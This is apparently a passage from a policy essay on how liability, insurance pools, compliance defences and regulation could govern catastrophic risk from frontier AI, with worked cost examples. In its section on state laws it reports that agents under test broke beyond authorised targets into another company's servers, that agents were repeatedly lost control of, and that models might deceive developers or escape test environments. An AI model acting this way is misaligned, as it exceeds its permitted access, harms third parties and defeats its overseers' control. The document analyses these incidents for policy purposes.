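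The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand 10% to 14% in return. Five developers paying about $10 million a year each could then support $350 million to $500 million of cover, which might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Developers that score better on an independent safety index would pay less. But even a 50% discount would save a developer only $5 million a year, which will not persuade it to spend billions on safety.

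The contract must also define the disaster that triggers payment. If the fund pays only after a court awards damages, victims may wait for years. Payment could instead follow a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of a certain amount of computing power. That would be faster, but the payout might not match the harm people suffered. Investors would also face losses just as their AI shares were falling, so they might demand a higher return than the proposal assumes. The bonds could pay victims quickly after a moderate disaster, but they would do little to deter a large one.

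### Nuclear power's pool and its cap

The American nuclear industry combines licensing with liability that is pooled and capped. In the 1950s, utilities would not build reactors without a limit on what they might owe, and insurers would not offer enough cover. So Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, and has since extended it to 2065. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the reactors and sets their safety requirements, while the act determines who pays after an accident.

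The current amounts come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Amount available |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Shared assessment | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
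| 5% surcharge | The same owners, up to about $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
| Anything beyond about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The owners pay their assessments only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years. In return for the cap, operators give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims do not have to prove negligence. The act also avoids some of the double insurance that worries Geistfeld, because all other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. Victims' health insurance could still overlap with the act's coverage.

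The system has paid quickly when the harm was small. During the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, a partial meltdown in Pennsylvania, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later reimbursed lost wages. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million. No American accident has exceeded the first layer, so the shared assessment is untested. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion.

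This liability gives operators little reason to take care. If a single reactor caused $90 billion of harm, its operator would owe at most about $166 million beyond what its insurer paid, less than 0.2% of the total. Every other reactor's owner would owe the same amount, however safe its plant. Premiums reflect some differences between plants, because insurers have engineers inspect each site and charge more for a poor result. But the average premium for a site with one reactor is only about $1.1 million a year, so the surcharge is small compared with the cost of a major safety improvement.

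The cap is also an implicit subsidy, since operators do not have to insure against the harm above it. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) estimated the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982. They used the premiums for the first layer and an official estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident to work out how likely accidents of other sizes were. In 1998, Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes found that this method rested on a misreading of the insurance contracts, and their correction cut the estimates by a factor of about ten.

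Heyes later disowned both sets of figures. He explained in Regulation (2002) that the method assumes insurers know the true risk of a huge accident, which nobody does. He guessed that the subsidy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The top of that range cannot be right. A large reactor produces about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a subsidy of 30 cents per kilowatt-hour would come to about $2.4 billion a year. Heyes puts the damage from a worst-case accident at $100 billion. A fair premium of $2.4 billion would imply that each reactor had a 2.4% chance of such an accident every year, or more than two accidents a year across the 103 reactors covered at the time. Even the bottom of the range, about $40 million a year per reactor, would imply an accident roughly every 25 years across all 103. The subsidy certainly exists, but it is probably well below most of Heyes's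 range.

Nobody has shown how the cap affects safety. Heyes found little or no hard evidence, but thought a profit-seeking operator would clearly try harder to prevent a catastrophe if it had more to lose. Operators have other reasons to be careful, since a serious accident destroys an expensive plant and the company's reputation. A regulator also watches them, and Heyes observes that the cap puts most of the burden of preventing catastrophes on that regulator. The good American safety record does not show how much safer the plants would have been if their owners had faced full liability.

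A Canadian court case over a similar cap produced some evidence that regulation leaves room for liability to affect safety. The economist Ralph Winter testified about an internal memo from Ontario Hydro, a utility that ran nuclear plants. In his view, the memo showed that the company had discretion over safety even under regulation and looked for alternatives when improvements were expensive. This is one expert's reading of one memo, but liability could raise care above the regulated level only by influencing how companies use such discretion.

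Weil thinks the nuclear model is wrong for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so the public can reasonably bear the remaining risk, but nobody can write such rules for arbitrarily capable AI. The worked examples support his objection to a liability cap. The developer with an expected payout of $1.225 trillion reduced its risk slightly below the approved 1 in 1,000, and a $16 billion cap would send it back to that level. The loss would be much larger if the rules fell behind the technology. In the earlier example of an outdated requirement, liability saved society about $39 billion a year, and a $16 billion cap would eliminate that saving.

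The act also covers contractors that run nuclear facilities for the Department of Energy, and the government can take over all of their liability. In exchange, it can fine contractors for safety violations and bring criminal charges against employees who knowingly and wilfully break the rules. These penalties do not depend on an accident happening or on the contractor being able to pay for one, so they could also support an approved risk level for AI. But they give a company no reason to do more than the rules require.

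An AI pool would also need a better membership rule than the nuclear pool has. Reactors below 100 megawatts do not have to contribute to the shared assessment. One proposed plant would have six 77-megawatt reactors, or 462 megawatts in total, yet under current rules one insurance policy of no more than $74 million could cover all six. If a law set the threshold for AI developers by the size of each model, a company could similarly stay outside the pool by running many smaller systems together.

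The pool does not require the cap. A government could make every frontier developer contribute after a catastrophe and still hold the company that caused it liable up to the full value of its assets. Developers would probably resist, as the nuclear industry did in the 1950s. But Congress originally capped nuclear liability on the grounds that nobody would enter the industry otherwise, and that reason is much weaker for AI because developers have already built their systems without a cap.

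## When meeting the standard protects a company from lawsuits

The nuclear cap limits what a reactor's owner can owe. A compliance defence can reduce what a company owes to nothing if it has met its regulator's requirements. Depending on the law, compliance can bar a claim, count as evidence that the company took enough care, or make no difference.

The first worked example shows how each role affects care. The developer's system could cause a $5 billion accident, and every $20 million it spends on care halves the probability. The developer must spend $40 million to meet the approved risk of 1%, but $60 million would be best for society. In this example, the developer can pay damages in full, victims always sue, and a court that ignored the approval would require $60 million of care.

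| Role of compliance | Care under strict liability | Care under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Bars the claim | $40 million | $40 million |
| Counts as evidence of sufficient care | $60 million | $40 million or $60 million |
| Makes no difference | $60 million | $60 million |

If meeting the standard protects the developer from lawsuits, it has no financial reason to spend more than $40 million on care. It can also profit from releasing systems that do more harm than good. With the earlier system that would earn $70 million, the developer would spend $40 million on care and keep $30 million, while strangers bore $50 million of expected harm.

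Evidence of care has no effect under strict liability, because the court does not consider how careful the company was. Under negligence, its effect depends on how much weight courts give it. The developer can spend $60 million on safety and be sure of winning, or spend $40 million and hope that the court accepts the government's approval as sufficient. If the court were certain to reject the approval, the developer would expect to pay $50 million in damages on top of the $40 million. Spending $40 million is therefore cheaper if the chance of acceptance is above 60%.

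When experts disagree about how much testing was enough, a jury may well settle on the one figure that a government has endorsed. If juries usually do this, the approved risk level becomes the courts' standard of care. Developers can then lose their incentive to reduce risk further, even if no statute shields those who comply from liability.

The same thing can happen with catastrophes. The developer with an expected payout of $1.225 trillion reduced its risk from the approved 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,225 under either liability rule. If a court applying negligence treats the approved level as sufficient, the developer stays at 1 in 1,000. The loss is much larger if courts accept compliance with an outdated requirement, because the saving of about $39 billion a year in the earlier example would disappear.

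Even a partial reduction in damages can remove the incentive to spend more on safety. If compliance halved the damages under strict liability, the developer with the $5 billion accident would stop at $40 million, because spending another $20 million would reduce its expected damages by only $12.5 million.

### Compliance in American courts

American courts ordinarily treat compliance with a regulation only as evidence of reasonable care. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the common law, a court can still find a compliant company negligent if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. A plaintiff can therefore argue that the regulation was too weak. Many states have made exceptions. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that their reforms include defences for companies whose products had federal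 approval or met federal standards.

Federal law can also displace state claims altogether, which lawyers call pre-emption. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) protects the makers of medical devices from state tort claims. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it ruled that FDA approval does not protect the makers of drugs. The plaintiff, a musician, had lost an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The company could have strengthened the warning on the drug's label without waiting for the FDA's permission.

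The two decisions differ mainly because Congress put a pre-emption clause in the law on devices but not in the law on drugs, so they do not show that devices need lawsuits less. The rule for devices does make economic sense in one respect, because a court is likely to add less when a regulator has examined a product more closely. The rule protects makers of devices that passed the FDA's full review before sale, but leaves makers open to most suits over devices that the agency cleared by a quicker route because they resembled older products.

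### Courts that frighten off useful products

The best economic case for protecting compliant companies comes from Schwartzstein and Shleifer, who start from the fact that courts make mistakes. In their model, a company decides whether to release a product and whether to take a precaution that costs c. The precaution does nothing for safe products, but unsafe ones ought to have it. After an accident, the court can see whether the company took the precaution, but it may misjudge whether the product needed it.

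Let π be the probability that an unsafe product causes an accident without the precaution, and m the chance that the court then mistakes it for a safe one. The smallest damages that make the company take the precaution are

d = c / [(1 − m)π].

A company with a safe product sensibly skips the precaution. But the product may still cause an accident, and the court may wrongly find that it was unsafe. If the company expects to pay more in damages than the product would earn, it does not release the product. This is a loss to society, because companies often collect only part of what their products are worth to others. The model assumes that the government cannot make up the difference with subsidies.

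Suppose, for example, that there are many AI systems, each worth $10 billion to society before counting any harm. The amount each developer collects ranges from $200 million to the full $10 billion, with developers spread evenly across that range. The precaution costs $2 billion. An unsafe system has a 10% chance of causing a $50 billion accident without the precaution and a 1% chance with it, while a safe system has a 5% chance either way. Courts always recognise an unsafe system, but they wrongly judge 40% of safe ones to be unsafe.

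Damages of $20 billion are then just enough to make developers of unsafe systems take the precaution. With damages that high, the developer of a safe system expects to pay $400 million (5% × 40% × $20 billion). If the developer would earn only $300 million from the system, it does not release it, and society loses $7.5 billion in benefits net of expected harm.

Now suppose that a regulator examines each system before release and decides whether it needs the precaution. A system that the regulator classes as safe complies as it is. The right treatment of that system in court depends on what happens if the regulator was wrong:

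- If an unsafe system is worth having even without the precaution, compliance should end liability. In the example, such a system does $5 billion of expected harm and $10 billion of good, so it passes this test.
- If an unsafe system is not worth having without the precaution, compliance should only reduce damages. This would be the case if the accident did $150 billion of harm, because the expected harm would then be $15 billion.

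In the $150 billion case, the best award against a compliant developer is $10 billion. The developer of a safe system then expects to pay $200 million. Every safe system earns at least that much, so none is kept off the market. The developer of an unsafe system that the regulator approved by mistake expects to pay $1 billion. This is less than the precaution costs, so the developer still does not take it, but it does not release the system if it would earn less than $1 billion.

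The liability that remains in this case therefore does not make companies take more care, and only keeps some dangerous systems off the market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's partial protection controls which companies operate. It does not support the idea that liability makes compliant companies take more care than the regulator demands.

They conclude that full protection should be rare. It might suit vaccines or treatments for the terminally ill, which can be worth having even if they have side effects that nobody warned of, but it would not suit airplane maintenance. An earlier version of the paper, *Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009), also mentions some existing safe harbours, such as one that protects people certified in cardiopulmonary resuscitation from liability for negligence if the attempt fails.

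Two features of the model limit how far it applies to frontier AI. First, a developer with a safe system can always avoid liability by taking the precaution, so court errors never have to cost it more than the precaution would. Those errors therefore do serious damage only when the precaution costs a large part of what the system would earn, as a year's delay might but a week of extra tests would not. Second, companies in the model can pay whatever a court awards. A developer with only $250 billion to lose would escape 97.5% of the damages from a $10 trillion catastrophe, so fear of excessive awards is a poor reason to excuse it from the remaining 2.5%.

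### When the regulator knows less than the developer

Schwartzstein and Shleifer's case for protection depends on the regulator being able to tell safe products from unsafe ones. They show that if courts and regulators make the same errors, regulation alone never does better than courts alone. A court has an advantage because it knows that an accident happened, which is evidence that the product was unsafe. They suggest that a regulator no more skilled than the court might do at least as much good by testifying as an expert after the accident.

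In the model, protecting compliant companies is worthwhile only if a large enough share of the products the regulator approves are actually safe. In the example with the $50 billion accident, that share must be at least 88%. If half of all systems are safe and the regulator approves unsafe systems as often as it rejects safe ones, it can therefore misclassify at most 12% of systems. With the $150 billion accident, even reducing a compliant company's damages is justified only if the regulator misclassifies no more than about one system in 200. If it does worse, compliance should make no difference in court.

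These requirements are demanding partly because, in the example, court errors keep only about 2% of safe systems off the market. If court errors kept out many more, protection from lawsuits could be justified even with a less accurate regulator. But the regulator has to be more accurate when the possible harm is larger, and a regulator of frontier AI would be judging the rarest and largest harms with the least data.

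Protection also does the most damage when the developer knows, but the regulator doesn't, that its system is riskier than the regulator believes. Suppose the regulator thinks the system with the $5 billion accident starts from a 4% risk, so it requires $40 million of care to reduce the risk to 1%. The developer knows the starting risk is really 8%. If compliance protects it from liability, it spends $40 million and leaves a 2% risk, so care and expected harm total $140 million. If it remains strictly liable, it spends $80 million and the total is $105 million. The protection therefore costs society $35 million, compared with $5 million when the regulator's estimate is right.

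The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Wyeth v. Levine*, observing that drug makers have better access than the FDA to information about their products, especially once patients are using them and new risks appear. This is at least as true of AI developers, who can watch how millions of people use their systems. A law could withdraw protection from a developer that hid what it knew, but victims would have to prove that the developer had hidden it.

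### Evidence from vaccines and implants

Medicine provides some evidence about what protecting companies from lawsuits does in practice, because regulators check drugs and devices closely before sale and patients have often been able to sue as well. W. Kip Viscusi and co-authors argued in 1994 that compliance with FDA rules should be a defence for drug makers, since the agency already weighs a drug's benefits against its risks. Tomas Philipson, Eric Sun and Dana Goldman later argued that such a defence works if the FDA demands more safety than the threat of lawsuits would produce, because liability then raises the price of drugs without making them safer.

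Philipson, Sun and Goldman tested the idea on vaccines. In the 1980s, according to Ball, vaccine makers were among the many businesses that could not afford liability insurance or could not get it at all. Congress responded with the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which began paying injured people from a fund in 1988 and sharply reduced the makers' exposure to lawsuits. Philipson, Sun and Goldman found that prices fell afterwards and that safety did not measurably worsen. Victims as a group may also get a larger share of the money. Ball cites estimates that about 85% of the program's spending reaches them, compared with roughly half of what defendants pay in tort cases.

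The vaccine program is good evidence that protecting companies from lawsuits can work when the regulator's tests are thorough. Vaccine trials involve thousands of people, and doctors keep reporting side effects after approval, but no trial could rule out a rare AI catastrophe. The program also replaced lawsuits with another source of compensation, which a compliance defence alone would not provide.

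The evidence that liability discourages innovation is more mixed than the theory suggests. Liability can also encourage innovation, because companies that expect to pay for injuries have a reason to design safer products. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, Viscusi and Michael Moore found that higher liability costs were associated with more innovation when those costs were low or moderate, and with less only when they were very high. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised the ratio of product research spending to sales by about 15%.

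Medical implants show how liability can do damage. After the maker of a jaw implant went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won almost every case, but it and other suppliers stopped selling materials to implant makers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that implant patents fell by about a third compared with patents for other medical technologies. In 1998, Congress protected suppliers of such materials from most of these suits.

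The implant case supports protecting a supplier that has no control over what its customers make and little to gain from selling to them. It is a weaker reason to protect AI developers. DuPont could not change the Teflon to make a badly designed implant safe, but an AI developer can train its system to refuse dangerous requests and can cut off customers who misuse it.

### Certification in exchange for protection

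Ball, a policy researcher who was a fellow at Fathom, proposes protecting AI developers from some lawsuits if they accept outside oversight. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit it every year and certify that it met the standards. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its system.

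A developer would lose this protection for behaviour that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent (far worse than ordinary carelessness), and its private regulator could also withdraw it. The protection would not cover harm from the developer's own use of its systems, or claims under other statutes, such as consumer protection law. Ball says developers should still be open to suit if, for example, a system escapes from its test environment and defrauds people on the internet.

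Ball compares AI to electricity and telephones. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he argues that holding the supplier of a general-purpose technology liable for every misuse would amount to making it pay for the faults of civilisation. He also expects victims to sue whichever company has the most money. For example, a Chinese start-up built its AI agent, Manus, partly on Anthropic's model. If Manus had caused harm, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, even if it had little to do with the harm.

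The comparison with telephones is weaker than it looks. Ball himself says that only a frontier developer can take primary responsibility for certain safeguards, including monitoring for illicit requests and making systems resist attempts to get around their restrictions. A phone company does not listen to calls and block the fraudulent ones. Because AI developers can prevent some misuse cheaply, making them pay for it could change their behaviour. Ball's worry about deep pockets is more persuasive, but courts could also deal with it by dividing damages according to each company's part in the harm.

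Because joining is voluntary, the scheme could produce more care than lawsuits do. Suppose the developer with the $5 billion accident is strictly liable for misuse but has only a 50% chance of having to pay damages. Without a certificate, it would spend $40 million on care and expect to pay $25 million in damages, so it would accept any certificate that cost less than $65 million. If a private regulator required $60 million of care, the developer would join and spend the first-best amount, rather than the $40 million it would spend under the threat of lawsuits alone.

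This works only if developers face a real chance of having to pay damages. If that chance were one in ten, the same developer would take no care and expect to pay $20 million, so it would reject a certificate that cost more. Supporters of certification therefore have a reason to want strong liability for companies that do not join.

It also depends on the private regulators being strict. Developers would prefer one that required $35 million of care to one that required $60 million. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke the licence of a negligent private regulator, and every developer that regulator had certified would then lose protection. That gives each developer a reason to avoid a regulator with careless customers. But developers would know that a commission might hesitate to expose several of the country's largest AI companies to lawsuits at once.

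Ball also offers weaker versions. The full protection could apply only to incidents below some size, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that size, the developer could have no protection, or the court could presume that the developer had been careful unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. A version with no protection above $500 million would preserve much of the benefit of liability, because frontier developers can pay for accidents far larger than that. It would still remove the incentive to prevent many small frauds, along with any reduction in catastrophic risk that precautions against those frauds would bring.

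### Strict liability regardless of compliance

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a proposal in the opposite direction. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, Tsalidis (2026) argues that frontier developers should face the same strict liability as other companies that carry out extremely dangerous activities. Any state could adopt Tsalidis's model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*.

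The bill would make developers strictly liable if an AI model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It contains no defence for developers that complied with safety standards, and they could not avoid liability by arguing that the model had acted on its own. Companies that only use or resell a model would be exempt from the bill, though not from other laws. A developer that published its model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after the release.

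| | Ball's proposal | The model bill |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from customers' misuse | No tort claims against a certified developer, with exceptions for serious misconduct | Strict liability if the model caused a catastrophe |
| Harm from the developer's own use | Ordinary tort law | Strict liability if the model caused a catastrophe |
| Smaller harms | The same as for larger ones, unless the law sets a limit | Existing law |
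| Effect of meeting safety standards | Protection from suits over misuse | None |

The bill would give developers the right incentive to prevent a $5 billion accident, regardless of what a regulator had approved. It would do much less to strengthen their incentive to prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe, because it does not require them to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets and so would not increase the amount they can lose.

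The bill would also leave courts with the hard question of whether an AI system caused the harm when someone misused it. If a terrorist used a system to help make a weapon, strict liability would mean the victims didn't have to prove that the developer was careless. They would still have to prove that the system caused the deaths, and the developer could argue that the terrorist would have succeeded without it.

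### State laws and the suit against OpenAI

Neither of the two main American state laws on frontier AI gives developers a compliance defence. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. These duties add to any others and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same wording. New York's governor signed the final version in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

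The RAISE Act does not let victims sue a developer for breaking the act itself. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's law also lets only the attorney general seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. Penalties of this size could not by themselves make a $20 million precaution worthwhile for a developer. Both laws leave victims free to bring ordinary tort claims, which could cost a developer far more.

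Neither law sets an approved risk level. Developers write their own frameworks, and the laws punish developers who don't follow them. A developer sued for negligence could show the jury that it had followed its published framework, as the law requires. If juries accepted this as sufficient care, developers would in effect be writing their own legal standard and would have a reason to promise little.

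California's case against OpenAI shows how far general law can reach beyond these rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. It also alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that OpenAI has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

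The state relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about activities that endanger the community, so it does not need a rule written for AI. SB 53 might not even have required OpenAI to report such an incident. Most of its definition of a critical safety incident concerns deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. A break-in that hurts nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage would count only if the model had also deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

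Ball's certification would probably not have protected OpenAI here. According to KQED, OpenAI itself had told the models to hack as part of the test, though not to break into another company's servers, so no customer had misused them. The claims also rest partly on a statute, and Ball's certification would not protect against statutory claims. The Future of Life Institute's bill might not apply either, unless the harm reached one of its thresholds.

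Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the attorney general wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Both remedies differ from ordinary damages. An order to change practices would work like regulation, since it would apply before the next accident and would not depend on what OpenAI could afford to pay. Taking the profits would remove the gain from taking too little care, even when the harm was small or hard to measure. If a compliance defence covered claims like these, the state would lose both remedies whenever a company had met a weak standard.

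Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT, and its claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Proof that OpenAI had met every industry standard could help defeat the negligence claim but not the strict liability claim. OpenAI has already made a similar point about the California case. Boone reports that the company objected to being singled out by the state for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. If courts applying negligence accepted such an argument, the laboratories' shared practices could become the standard of care, however lax they were.

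## What regulation and lawsuits reveal or hide about risk

A regulator needs to know how dangerous a system is before approving it, and a court needs to know what went wrong in an accident. With frontier AI, most of this information is in the developers' test results, usage logs and internal messages. The law also influences how hard developers look for dangers and how much they disclose.

### Why a developer may prefer not to know

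A developer that tests its system for dangers creates records that victims' lawyers can use later. As Ramakrishnan points out, the records may help prove that the system caused the harm. They may also show that the developer knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. The records could also help the developer by showing that it was careful. But if it expects them to hurt more than they help, it has a reason not to test, and not to follow up on or report a worrying result.

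Suppose a system has a 10% chance of containing a flaw, and a flawed system has a 10% chance of causing a $5 billion accident. The expected harm is $50 million. A $5 million test would detect the flaw, and a $50 million repair would halve the expected harm from it. Testing the system and repairing any flaw would cost $10 million on average and prevent $25 million of expected harm. The next table shows what a strictly liable developer would expect to spend on the test, the repair and damages.

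| Chance of having to pay after an accident | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test |
|---|---|---|
| 80% with or without test records | $40 million | $30 million |
| 20% without test records, 80% with them | $10 million | $30 million |

If the records make no difference in court, liability leads the developer to test. But if victims can rarely win without the records, the developer saves $20 million by not testing. Without liability, it would save only the $5 million price of the test. Liability would therefore stop a developer from testing if it valued the results at $10 million for other reasons.

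If the repair removed the danger completely, the developer would lose nothing by testing, even where the test records helped victims. The disincentive to test is strongest for dangers nobody knows how to remove, because the records then document a risk that remains. Ramakrishnan notes that some of the most severe possible risks, such as AI systems evading human control, are still poorly understood.

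In this example, a regulation that required the test would solve the problem, because liability would then give the developer reason to fix the flaw. Once the developer had found the flaw and had the records, the $50 million repair would reduce its expected damages from $400 million to $200 million, so it would make the repair even if no rule required it.

American regulators can order tests or demand reports on hazards in several industries, including chemicals and cars. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI, so he thinks a self-interested AI company has even less reason to investigate than a self-interested chemical company. He accepts that AI developers do not act purely out of self-interest, but he sees no good reason to assume they are much more selfless than other makers of dangerous products.

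### How the liability rule changes what developers hide

Under strict liability, victims need to prove little beyond causation to win, so evidence about causes is especially costly to the developer. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing between publishing a model's weights and letting customers use the model on the developer's servers. The servers can log what customers do, and after a cyberattack those logs could show which model the attacker used. Victims would find this much harder to prove if the attacker had run a private copy from published weights.

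Suppose offering a model only through servers carries a 1% chance of a $1 billion attack, and victims could prove the model's role 90% of the time. Publishing the weights raises the chance of an attack to 3% but lowers the chance of proof to 10%. A strictly liable developer expects to pay $9 million if it uses servers and $3 million if it publishes, so strict liability favours the more dangerous choice. Under negligence, a court might consider it careful to use servers and careless to publish. The developer would then expect to pay nothing for using servers and $3 million for publishing.

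Negligence gives companies a stronger reason than strict liability does to hide a different kind of evidence, such as a memo in which staff warn about a danger. A negligence case depends on how the company behaved, so such a memo can decide it. The memo matters less under strict liability, but it can still hurt the company, because juries award punitive damages, and more for pain and suffering, when a company looks bad. A legislature could abolish those awards, but Ramakrishnan thinks this would do more harm than good, since compensatory damages alone can leave companies with too little reason to be careful.

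Negligence also lets a careful developer cite its tests in its defense. After Adam Raine, a teenager, killed himself, his family sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him. The company replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and published the results.

A developer that skips a safety test might still escape liability if victims had to prove that the test would have prevented their injury. Weil considers this a serious weakness of negligence, because nobody can trace the causes of an AI system's behaviour through its inner workings. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement. When a company failed to warn of a danger, for example, courts may presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. If courts did not also relax the requirement for skipped safety tests, the least informed developers would often have the strongest defence.

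### Why Ramakrishnan defends negligence but wants regulation

Ramakrishnan still prefers negligence as the main liability rule. It lets courts consider benefits that the developer does not collect, such as when a system helps thousands of companies repair their software. It also covers accidents that the special rules on defective products don't cover because nobody sold or distributed anything, such as when a thief steals a model's weights or a system escapes during internal testing.

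He also disputes economists' usual claim that negligence cannot control the activity level. A court could find that releasing a dangerous system was itself careless, no matter how well the developer had prepared. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Treating release itself as careless would bring negligence closer to strict liability, but courts will find that judgment easier to make about a drug with known side effects than about an AI system whose risks experts dispute.

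His other argument concerns harms that would bankrupt the developer. He imagines a company with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes. The costs and risks below are his, and the totals are calculated from them.

| Programme | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Developer's total cost under strict liability | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
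| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. Ramakrishnan says that negligence would give it a significant incentive to adopt either of the two better programmes, but his figures support this only for the advanced one. If a court accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million and owe nothing, compared with $60 million under the basic programme. The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but the developer would not choose it under either rule, because it costs $200 million even if it guarantees victory in court.

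Negligence therefore cannot replace regulation for very large harms, and Ramakrishnan agrees. He adds that no choice of liability rule would remove the incentive to avoid investigating. Legislatures could counter it with new penalties for developers that lose a lawsuit, and he suggests four:

- Extra damages if the developer did not discover and disclose the harm, or did not make a reasonable effort to.
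- Extra damages if it did not regularly employ competent, independent experts to investigate that kind of risk.
- Personal liability for its directors and officers if the harm was catastrophic and it had not employed such experts.
- Extra damages, fines or personal liability if it caused a catastrophe that it might have prevented with a specific precaution already in use at a comparable developer.

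These penalties would have to be large. In the testing example, if the developer has a 20% chance of paying when it has no test records, it would run the test only if damages for untested systems more than tripled. Extra damages also do little to deter a company that cannot pay the ordinary ones. Personal liability could still worry directors who would otherwise lose only their jobs and shares, even though their wealth would cover almost none of the damage from a catastrophe.

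All four penalties also depend on a victim winning in court, which is least likely when nobody has investigated. Ramakrishnan doubts the penalties could fully offset the incentive to stay ignorant. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and give independent parties the power to check that they do so before anyone is hurt.

### What lawsuits bring to light

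Lawsuits also uncover information that companies would rather keep private. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI moved up a model's launch to beat Google by one day and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. The case is about a suicide, but a habit of cutting tests short would also matter for catastrophic risks. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, which found that defect investigations in private lawsuits had helped start car recalls. He also cites research suggesting that companies fear damage to their reputation more than the payments.

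Negligence suits probably reveal more than strict liability suits, because the victim has to find out what the company did wrong. Ramakrishnan would weaken this requirement. If a chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, he would let the jury infer carelessness from that behaviour alone. This might reveal fewer documents, but he thinks it would be unfair to make a victim with a strong case pay for an investigation to inform the public. Lawyers would still look for evidence of fault, since it can increase the damages.

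Even a victim who has the documents may struggle to find an expert to explain them. Many of the people who understand frontier systems have worked for the developers and may still own shares in them. Independent testing organisations depend on the developers for access to the models. A regulator could hire its own specialists and demand access by law, without waiting for an accident.

Weil offers a different argument for liability, that it rewards developers for learning which precautions work. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million for accidents under strict liability. A $10 million research project that halved the risk would cut that expected cost by $25 million, even if no regulator or judge knew about the new method. Under negligence, a developer that already met the court's standard would save nothing. The discovery could even cost it money, because a court might then expect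 it to use the new method. A regulator can require established precautions but cannot easily order a company to invent better ones.

Strict liability can therefore encourage research into making systems safer while discouraging research into how dangerous they are. Developers often need to study the dangers before they can reduce them. Neither Weil nor Ramakrishnan measures which effect is stronger, but requiring tests and protecting the testers' independence would make liability less of a deterrent to studying dangers while still rewarding better precautions.

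### Why two monitors are harder to capture than one

Information about risk does little good if the official who has it keeps it secret. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) concludes that regulatory capture, in which officials serve the companies they oversee, is easier to prevent when one body inspects a company before an accident and a separate body investigates afterwards.

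In their model, a company chooses whether to take care. It receives a reward, which can stand for future permits or a good reputation, unless an accident happens or an inspector reports before any accident that it was careless. The company has no assets that the government could seize, but it has hidden money for bribes. A bribe can also be a future job.

An inspector who discovers carelessness can therefore sell silence. To prevent this, the government must pay the inspector enough for an honest report to beat the best bribe the company could offer. Bribes lose some of their value on the way to the official, and large ones lose proportionately more because they are harder to hide. The company gets the most for its money by spreading the bribe evenly over everything that might happen next:

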